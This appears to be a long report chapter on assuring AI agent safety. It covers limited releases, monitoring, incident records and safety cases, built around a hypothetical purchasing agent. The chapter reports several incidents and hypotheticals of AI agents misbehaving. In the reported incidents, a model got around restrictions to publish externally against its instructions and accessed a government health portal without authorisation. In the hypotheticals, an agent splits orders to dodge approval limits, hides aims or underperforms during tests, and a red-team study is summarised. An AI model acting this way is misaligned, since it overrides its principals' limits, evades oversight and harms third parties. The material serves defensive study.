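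Memory is harder to test. The developer resets the mock office after each run, so the agent always starts with an empty memory. Suppose that once in 10,000 tasks it saves a false note, such as "this supplier's invoices need no approval". The 3,000 test runs would have only a 26% chance of producing even one such note, and the reset would erase it before the agent could use it in a later task. The customer's agent would save about 20 false notes a month and keep using them until somebody deleted them. The developer could simulate months of work without a reset, but it can't know what real suppliers and employees will lead the agent to remember.

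Real suppliers and colleagues learn from the agent's answers, unlike the scripted ones in tests. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, several researchers failed to pass themselves off as an agent's owner before one found a way that worked. Employees can do something similar without bad intentions, by copying whatever wording got a colleague's order through fastest. Suppliers may use sales agents that try many wordings and keep the ones that bring in orders. Paying people to attack the agent for a few weeks won't reproduce what thousands of users learn over years.

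Customers also find new uses for an agent. Suppose the purchasing agent fails once in 100,000 ordinary orders but once in 500 refunds, and nobody tested it on refunds because nobody planned to use it for them. A customer with 200,000 ordinary orders a month sees about two failures. If the monthly total stays the same but refunds grow to 5% of it, the customer sees about 22, even though the agent hasn't changed.

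Finally, one fault can affect many copies of an agent at once. Suppose 500 customers each run a copy of the agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of paying a wrong invoice on a given day. If the failures are independent, about five copies fail each day, and 15 would be very unusual. But if the cause is a new invoice format that every copy misreads, all 500 might fail on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. The average is five a day in both cases, so a test that runs one copy at a time can't distinguish the two. Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

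### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. They involved a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use of the model, under monitoring.

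Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In the incidents OpenAI describes, the model got around technical restrictions meant to limit what it could reach.

One incident arose from conflicting instructions. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Under the contest's instructions, participants were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way to do this, where earlier models had given up, and submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. An agent built on another company's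 model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced one of those entries.

OpenAI also concluded that checking actions one at a time was inadequate, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For example, the purchasing agent could split a £9,000 order into three £3,000 orders, each below the amount at which it must ask the budget holder. A control that checks each order separately would allow all three.

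Better tests could probably have caught much of this. The contest entry failure occurred during an internal evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure the model's research ability. A safety evaluation with long tasks, conflicting instructions and blocked routes might have produced the failure earlier, but OpenAI designed such evaluations only after seeing what the model did.

#### The pause and the return

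OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the observed failures, and reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user then decides whether the work should continue.
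- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done.

To check the monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran and did no harm, but it could have destroyed other people's work if the machine had responded faster, so "low severity" may understate the risk of what the monitor missed.

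OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

OpenAI is reporting on itself. The failures are embarrassing, which gave it some reason not to publish, but the account also supports its policy of releasing models gradually and learning from use. The account doesn't include the number of sessions, incidents, replays or false alarms. If the replay contained 20 harmful actions, of which the old safeguards caught 5 and the new ones 15, the improvement would be large, but the 95% interval for the new catch rate would run from about 51% to 91%. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always take the same action in a replay, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction.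 The replay tested the monitor on situations its designers already knew about, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen.

### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

Outside researchers have also looked for failures in running agents. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw to set up six agents, four based on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had an owner, an email account, stored memory and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

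The study presents eleven main cases:

| Case | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1. A secret | An agent wiped its own email set-up to hide somebody's secret, but the message stayed on the mail provider's server |
| 2. Requests from strangers | Agents ran commands and disclosed email records for people who weren't their owners |
| 3. Private data | An agent refused to reveal a social security number, then sent the whole email that contained it |
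| 4. Loops | Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days |
| 5. Overload | About ten large emails put a mail server out of action |
| 6. Provider limits | The model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| 7. Guilt | An agent that had published a researcher's name offered ever larger amends, and finally agreed to leave the chat server |
| 8. A false owner | An agent accepted an impostor as its owner in a new private channel |
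| 9. Teaching | One agent helped another learn to download research papers |
| 10. Planted rules | An agent followed rules that an outsider could edit, and passed them on to another agent |
| 11. Slander | An agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts |

Two failures depended on whether the agent's memory carried over between interactions. In case 8, the agent detected the impostor in the original channel because the account number behind the display name was wrong. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicion and obeyed instructions to delete its own files. In case 10, the agent's memory contained a link to a shared document, so the outsider could change its behaviour later by editing the document. A developer would miss the first fault by testing each agent in a single channel, and the second by resetting the memory after each run. Now that both faults are known,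 developers can reproduce them in tests.

Agents can also adapt usefully. In one of five further cases in which agents mostly resisted, a researcher asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. After the agents exchanged summaries of their work, the one that had refused warned the other about the pattern of requests, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Sharing information, which had spread the planted rules in case 10, made an agent safer here.

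These cases can't be turned into failure rates, because Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, which requires only one example of each. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Ten breaches would be 5% of 200 attempts but 0.2% of 5,000. Dividing the eleven cases by two weeks wouldn't give a valid rate either, since case 9 is mainly a success, case 6 concerns the provider's service, and case 11 took place after the two weeks had ended.

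The set-up was also harsher in some ways than most customers' would be, because the agents had very broad permissions and researchers were invited to attack them. It was milder in that people started most of the agents' actions, partly because the functions for running agents on a schedule often broke down. The configuration also changed during the study, when the team upgraded OpenClaw.

Shapira and colleagues separate faults that better engineering would probably fix from deeper ones. Giving an agent its owner's permanent account number would partly fix the impostor problem on Discord. The planted rules are harder to fix because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which is which. For the purchasing agent, the first kind of fault needs a repair and a retest, while the second needs limits outside the model, such as a payment service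 that checks approvals itself.

### How long discovery can take

The researchers in that study were looking for failures, but a failure can stay hidden for months when nobody is looking. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency that handles the country's public health insurance payments. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

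The model was in training and evaluation, so this isn't an operation-only failure in the strict sense. It is still one of the best-documented examples of slow discovery, because the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of correspondence about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
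| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The access took place within about an hour. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review of earlier activity. The government didn't detect it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

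In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by its long-running model since restoring access. The Medicare incident was by then a month old, and OpenAI hadn't noticed it. The incident doesn't contradict the report, because it arose in training and evaluation, while the report covered internal use after redeployment. But it shows that a report of no observed failures is reassuring only if somebody has searched thoroughly for them.

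Real-time monitoring can help developers discover such failures sooner. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had enabled the company to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours.

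Australia may introduce reporting rules, but press accounts differ on how firm they are. Infobae reports that immediate reporting will become mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, and set no rule or start date. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would also not have affected the first 54 days of the Medicare case.

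### What incident records leave out

Developers can learn from incident records what can go wrong, but rarely how often. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing gives the Medicare case a title, a date, a short description and a count of five reports. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would also need the number of similar runs in which nothing happened. One unauthorised access in 1,000 blocked research tasks would be alarming, while one in 100 million would suggest a very rare fault.

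A large number of runs doesn't solve this by itself. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but most of them may never have given a model a reason to seek data it wasn't authorized to access. As with Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, only the runs in which an agent faced a similar situation are relevant, and finding them means searching the records of successful and uneventful runs too.

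The number of incidents is also uncertain. IT-Online relays OpenAI's descriptions of activity affecting four Australian agencies. At one, it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible. At another, the downloaded material appears to have been public, and the AI agents' attempts to get past access controls failed. The review found between one and four incidents, depending on how an incident is defined.

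Early records can also be wrong. In its first email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). The later statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone who had rated the incident's severity from the email would have had to revise that rating.

Developers should also record searches that find nothing. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is more informative than reporting nothing, but the developer would still need to know how likely the search was to detect a case if there was one. A useful incident record would therefore include the configuration,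 the active safeguards, how people discovered the failure, how long that took, and the number of comparable runs they searched.

### Limited release as a source of evidence

A developer can collect these missing numbers by releasing the agent to a few users first and monitoring every session. Suppose the purchasing agent makes an unauthorised payment once in 10,000 sessions, the limited release has 20,000 sessions, and the monitor catches half of such payments. The developer should expect two unauthorised payments and one alert. The chance of at least one alert is

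1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.5)^20,000, or about 63%.

There is a 14% chance that no unauthorised payment happens, and a 23% chance that at least one happens but the monitor misses them all, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

The result depends heavily on the monitor:

| Share of failures caught | Chance of an alert in 20,000 sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance of an alert | Failures expected in those sessions |
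| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 86% | 30,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 63% | 60,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 300,000 | 30 |

The last column does not depend on how rare the failure is. If unauthorised payments were ten times rarer, the developer would need ten times as many sessions, but the expected number of payments would be the same. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of noticing a fault must therefore expect about six occurrences if the monitor catches half of them, and can reduce that number only by improving the monitor.

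A release that triggers no alerts still puts a useful upper limit on the failure rate. If the monitor catches half of the failures, 20,000 sessions count as 10,000 in the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000. At that limit there could be up to 60 unauthorised payments a month, compared with up to 200 after the original 3,000 runs. The new evidence also comes from real tasks.

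This calculation requires the monitor's catch rate, which the developer can estimate by planting harmless imitations of past failures and measuring the share that the monitor flags. The estimate may be too high for new kinds of failure, which the monitor's designers haven't prepared for. If the monitor catches half of the planted failures but only a tenth of the new ones, the chance of an alert about a new one is 18%, rather than the 63% calculated from the planted failures.

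False alarms can undermine a monitor too. If it wrongly pauses 1% of the 20,000 sessions, users will see about 200 false alarms along with the one real alert. In OpenAI's system, the user decides whether a paused session should continue. Someone who has dismissed dozens of false alarms and wants the work finished may well dismiss the real one. Someone who doesn't need the order should review alerts about the purchasing agent's payments.

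The sessions also have to resemble later use. The 20,000 sessions equal about three days of the customer's work. If they are run in three days, no copy of the agent will have memories more than three days old, and employees will hardly have begun to adapt. Giving the agent a tenth of the customer's tasks for a month produces the same number of sessions and a better chance of seeing slow changes. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, a company's own staff may give an agent difficult work but are unlikely to send it forged invoices.

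### When the first discovery comes too late

A limited release reveals failures by letting them happen, which is acceptable when the worst single failure would be small or reversible. A hard spending limit, like the one for tests with live tools, can keep the loss small. Without a limit, the first unauthorised payment might be more than the customer can afford, and discovering it promptly would not recover the money.

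Some harm is irreversible even when it has no immediate effect. OpenAI quickly closed its model's contest entry, but other people had already read it and benefited from using the method. If the purchasing agent posted a supplier's confidential prices on a public website, deleting the post would be just as ineffective.

A tolerable fault can become serious if it goes undetected for long. At one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks and 200,000 tasks a month, about 36 such payments would occur in the 54 days that OpenAI took to find the Medicare incident. If a fault affects every copy at once, all 500 customers may have lost money before anyone reads the first alert. Updating five customers first protects the other 495 from a bad update, but not from an external trigger, such as a new invoice format that reaches everyone on the same morning.

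OpenAI recommends combining pre-release tests with monitoring and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version. Monitoring and rollback can prevent a failure from recurring, but not from happening the first time. If a single unauthorised payment could ruin a customer, the developer has to block it with a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting a failure first, or leave payments out of the release.

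## From test results to a safety claim

The purchasing agent's developer now has several kinds of evidence, including 3,000 clean runs, replayed tasks and a payment service that rejects any payment without a matching approval. No single item shows that the agent is safe enough to release. The developer needs an argument that connects the evidence to that conclusion and that others can check.

### Claim, argument and evidence

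Engineers in safety-critical industries write such arguments down as assurance cases. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also requires the argument to be defensible. The claim is the statement the developer wants others to accept, the evidence is what the developer has observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

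*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, so it asks for a clear, checkable argument that ideally ends in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It expects that a full safety case could take hundreds of pages.

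A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. For example, the developer might argue that the agent is safe because 3,000 runs were clean. The test log may be missing some failed runs, which would make the evidence wrong. The log may be accurate, but the agent may have recognised that the office was a mock-up, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Or a trial customer may already have reported an unauthorised payment, which directly contradicts the claim.

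A short case for the purchasing agent could start from this claim: "In the tested configuration, buying office goods for this customer, the agent makes at most one unauthorised payment per 100,000 tasks." That would allow up to two such payments a month. This limit is the product of two others. The 3,000 clean runs suggest that the agent attempts an unauthorised payment in at most one task in 1,000. The developer also sent 300 unapproved payments straight to the payment service, which rejected them all, so the service probably lets through at most one in 100.

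| Evidence | Premise it supports | A possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A record of the running configuration, compared with the tested one | The developer deploys what it tested | The record leaves out the scaffold's instructions |
| Scenarios taken from real purchasing tasks | The test conditions represent use | The past tasks include no forged invoices |
| Two graders, and a person who reads 300 trajectories | The grader catches the failures that matter | All three work from the same incomplete list of requirements |
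| Paired runs with and without an obvious sign of a test | The agent behaves in the test as it would in use | The agent recognised both versions as tests |
| 3,000 clean runs, each of a different scenario | The sample is large enough for the claimed rate | Many scenarios differ only in wording |
| A retest rule and a monitor | Nothing relevant changes after release | The monitor misses slow changes |
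| 300 rejected payments | None, but the case then relies less on the agent's own behaviour | The agent can edit the approval record |

The developer can respond to each defeater by collecting more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. For example, it could add forged invoices to the scenarios or remove the agent's access to the approval record. The case covers only payments, so a claim that the agent keeps suppliers' prices confidential would need a separate argument.

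### What tests can do for different claims

How much a clean test record is worth depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Example | What tests can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A capability is present | The agent can get round the approval step | One verified success is enough |
| A rate lies below a bound | It attempts an unauthorised payment in fewer than one task in 1,000 | Enough clean runs support the claim for tasks like those in the test |
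| A capability is absent | It cannot get round the approval step | Failed attempts support the claim only if the tester tried hard enough |
| A hidden aim is absent | It does not secretly favour one supplier | Clean runs add little if the agent would hide the aim during a test |

Failure on easier versions of a task, like failure under stronger elicitation, can support a claim that an agent lacks a capability. If the agent can't change a file's permissions even when the tester tells it where the file is, it is unlikely to find the file and change them unaided. This reasoning fails if the agent is underperforming on purpose, so the claim about its capability depends on a claim about its aims.

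If an agent has a hidden aim, the tester has to overcome more than the difficulty of the task. For example, an agent that secretly favours one supplier might compare prices fairly whenever it thinks somebody is checking.

### The case against behavioural evidence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can support the last kind of claim. Their argument has four premises:

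1. Laws and guidelines increasingly require evidence that a model lacks dangerous properties, such as hidden objectives.
2. Developers and evaluators mostly answer with behavioural evidence, meaning that they give the model tasks or attacks and record what it does.
3. A model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A record that fits both models equally well can't show which of them the tester had.

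It follows that behavioural evidence can't establish the absence that the rules require.

The step from the third premise to the fourth depends on how often an agent with a hidden bias would reveal it in testing. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent secretly favours one supplier. If such an agent would never reveal the bias in a test, that chance is still 2% after 3,000 clean runs. If it would reveal the bias once in 100,000 runs, the chance falls only to 1.9%. But if it would reveal the bias once in 1,000 runs, it would have only a 5% probability of producing 3,000 clean runs, and the chance that the agent is biased falls to about 0.1%.

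Clean runs therefore cannot rule out a model that hides its misbehavior perfectly, though they are good evidence against one that hides it carelessly. Seth and Sankarapu show that perfect hiding is possible, but not that it is common. The experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that many current models still misbehave when they suspect a test, but this gives little support to a safety claim that must also cover the developer's next model.

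The first premise is easier to dispute. One of Seth and Sankarapu's main examples is California's SB-53, a law on the most capable models. They say it requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that such an assessment means little unless the developer can also show that dangerous properties are absent. But they acknowledge that many rules may deliberately require a documented process instead of a verified result, in which case the rules require less than the paper's title suggests.

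#### The audit gap in 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu call the mismatch between what rules presume and what outsiders can check the "audit gap". They measure it on a scale of access to a model:

- behavioural access, in which a tester only uses the model and observes its outputs
- documents about the model
- partial access to its internal activity, usually under a contract
- full access to its weights, training data and training process
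- inspection by a state with legal powers.

The audit gap is the distance between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators normally have.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if that kind of evidence can't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. If the purchasing agent's developer refuses to share its mock office, its claim about unauthorised payments is fragile for the first reason. A claim that the agent has no hidden preference for a supplier would be fragile for the second reason, even if the developer shared everything.

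Their review covers 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. Seventeen are governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four serve as comparisons, including a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of the 17, they rate 14 amber, meaning that outsiders could partly verify the claims with better access. Two are red, because verification would need access that evaluators don't have at scale. Only Singapore's scheme, which combines a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is partly green. Its claims are mostly ones that tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs.

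The ratings don't consistently follow the formal definition. Seven of the amber instruments assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so under that definition they should have no gap. SB-53 is red and the article of the EU AI Act on the riskiest general-purpose models is amber, though both assume the same access. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have rated whether the evidence could support the claims, which is a reasonable question but not the one the definition covers.

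They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They say that the ratings are partly a matter of judgement and that their claim that the gap is widening is qualitative. The argument about what governments demand depends on these ratings, but the logical argument about hidden properties doesn't.

### Replies to the argument

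Defenders of behavioural testing can argue that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already act on probabilistic bounds, and that good tests combined with a safety case could provide such bounds for AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that a tester can break down into measurable parts, but object that aircraft and medical devices fail in better-understood ways than AI does, within limits set by physics or chemistry. The purchasing agent is somewhere in between, because its developer can't predict everything the model will do but can set firm limits on what the payment service will accept.

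Researchers on AI control take that idea further by trying to design deployments in which the risk stays low whether or not the model has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to evidence about the model itself, because control works only as long as the safeguards hold. The safeguards also have to suit the particular bad aim. The payment service would not stop an agent that favours one supplier, because the budget holder approves each of those payments. A program that independently collects competing quotes might catch it.

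An alternative to behavioural evidence is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, most flags would be false if deception were rare. If one in 1,000 of the purchasing agent's tasks involved deception, a month of 200,000 tasks would produce about 195 correct flags and 2,000 false ones.

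Other results are worse. Some newer interpretability methods have performed no better than simple baselines, and the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried could not reliably detect when a model had silently recognised a test. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap, and for this reason they propose a voluntary pilot, not a legal requirement. For each claim, a developer would supply three kinds of evidence:

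- a probe that predicts the behaviour from the model's internal activity
- activation patching, which replaces part of that activity to see whether the behaviour depends on it
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent evaluator would rerun all three inside a secure computing environment and publish the results, including failures. The simpler parts are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is not yet feasible for models above about 400 billion.

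The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that their proposal could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A probe can give repeatable results without detecting the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. They answer that agreement among three methods is more convincing than the result of any one. That is true only to the extent that the methods don't fail for the same reason, and in the pilot the evaluator would rerun all three with the developer's own code.

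### Tests that share a flaw

Suppose each of a developer's tests wrongly passes 20% of unsafe agents. If the tests fail independently, three of them together pass only 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they share a flaw which lets every unsafe agent through, such as a mock office that any agent can recognise:

| Number of tests | Chance that an unsafe agent passes all, no shared flaw | The same, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
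| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After three tests, further tests in the same mock office would add almost nothing, because an unsafe agent would still have at least a 10% chance of passing them all. A fourth test without the office's flaw would help much more. Even if it missed half of all unsafe agents, it would cut that chance from 10.7% to about 5.4%.

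The short case for the purchasing agent has the same weakness. Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 100 assumes that the payment service is as good at stopping the agent's mistakes as it was at stopping the 300 test payments. But suppose the agent can write to the approval record, and in a tenth of its unauthorised attempts it has misread a message and recorded an approval that nobody gave. The service will accept those payments, so the limit rises from one in 100,000 tasks to at least one in 10,000, or 20 payments a month. The 300 test payments could not have revealed this, because the developer sent them without involving the agent.

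A developer can measure some of this overlap by planting faults. For example, it might build 100 faulty versions of the agent and find that each of two tests misses 20 of them. If the tests are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second test adds little to the first. This method measures overlap only for the faults the developer thought to plant.

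A review can share a flaw with the safety case it examines, such as an error in the data. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions a review of that safety case in which the reviewers disputed some details but agreed that the developer had shown the risk to be very low. Their agreement is useful evidence about the reasoning, but if they relied on the developer's data, it is weaker evidence that the data were right.

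### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a carefully reviewed case can rest on a mistake that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility in the estimate. Let s be the risk that the argument arrives at, d the chance that the argument is wrong, and w the risk if it is wrong. The overall risk is then

(1 − d) × s + d × w.

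Suppose a developer argues that the risk of an unauthorised payment is one in a million per task. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 51 in a million (0.95 + 50). Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer had argued for a risk of one in a billion instead, the overall risk would still be about 50 in a million. Halving the chance of error in the original example would lower the overall risk from 51 to about 26 in a million.

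The doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If the developer is only 53% sure that all six premises hold, and the risk is again one in 1,000 if any of them fails, the overall risk is about 470 in a million.

The hardest number to justify is the risk if the argument is wrong, because the developer has to estimate it without relying on the argument. Using one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 lowers the 51 to about 6, and using one in 100 raises it to about 500. A developer could take the figure from an older agent's failure rate, or from the highest rate that the customer's payment controls would tolerate. Either choice is open to challenge, but leaving the term out means assuming that the argument can't be wrong.

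The figure of 51 in a million is an average over two very different situations. At 200,000 tasks a month, the developer should expect about one unauthorised payment every five months if the argument is right and about 200 a month if it is wrong, rather than the average of about 10 a month. A well-monitored limited release could show which situation holds within days.

Another 3,000 clean runs would lower the overall risk from 51 to about 4 in a million, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would rarely produce that many clean runs. But if the argument is wrong because the agent behaves better in tests than in deployment, the new runs would be clean anyway and the risk would stay at 51 in a million.

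### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern deployment, but an agent can do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

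OpenAI's technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, stopping a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. An urgent alert would go to a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

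The proposal also includes an organised search for defeaters. According to Bu's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not help write the case looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a newly found problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

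In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implements them, but doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the guidelines rely on listing risks, which can't cover a risk that nobody has listed. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

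Another critic, Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, reads OpenAI as assuming that training must go ahead and then trying to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. A safety case can serve either standard, since its main claim can be "we have reduced the risk" or "this run can't reach anyone else's computers". The second claim is much harder to support but easier for an outsider to refute.

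The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they would not have governed the release of a purchasing agent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

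Its leaders later went further and proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed set limits on capability. OpenAI wants to base those limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A claim that a model is still below such a limit would be fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition.

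## How to state residual risk

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and most people who decide whether to use an agent will read only the conclusion. For the purchasing agent, that reader is the customer's finance director, who has to decide whether the company can accept the remaining risk. The developer should give her a short statement of that risk that is accurate on its own.

### Measured, estimated and unmeasured

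Measured risk is estimated by counting failures in test runs. The purchasing agent made no unauthorised payments in 3,000 runs, so at 95% confidence it makes them in at most 0.1% of tasks like those in the test.

Estimating risk requires a further inference. For example, the safety case's limit of one unauthorised payment in 100,000 tasks holds only if the payment service stops the agent's own mistakes as reliably as it stopped the test payments.

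The developer cannot defend a number for uncertainty that has not been measured. For example, nobody has seen how the agent behaves after six months of accumulated memory. The developer can still describe what might go wrong and how much damage it could do.

A single label can hide differences in the evidence behind it. Suppose three developers each call their agent's risk of unauthorised payments "low". The first has 3 million clean runs on realistic tasks. The second has 3,000 clean runs and a good record with an earlier version. The third has never tested payments, but its engineers see no reason to worry. A customer could reasonably give the first agent a company account, start the second on small payments, and not let the third pay for anything.

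Anthropic's 2026 ratings of misalignment risk show how a label can mislead even when the developer chooses it carefully. Misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers and users intend. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model on 24 July, rates the risk as "very low". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the rating to "low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps that rating.

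Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic had also become less sure of what its tests miss. A one-word label can't express both the improvement in measured behaviour and the greater uncertainty, so anyone comparing the labels would conclude only that Opus 5.5 is riskier than Opus 5.

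The labels also differ slightly in scope. The Opus 5 rating covers "significantly harmful outcomes", while the later ratings cover catastrophic harm. Much of the information is in the qualifications attached to the labels. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and the full rating for Opus 5 is very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

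Mistakes in a label are also hard to spot. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had given the risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low". A reader could have noticed the mismatch but had no figure to check which label was right.

Anyone who grades residual risks in words has to say what range of probability each word covers, ideally in a published scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but a 10% chance of that would be alarming.

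### A weak statement and a strong one

A weak statement for the purchasing agent might read: "Extensive testing found no unauthorised payments, and we assess the residual risk as low." Every word of it could be true. A strong statement for the same agent would contain:

| Item | What the developer states |
| --- | --- |
| Configuration | Release 3.2, with the model version, instructions, 20 tools and permissions in the attached record, buying office goods for this customer |
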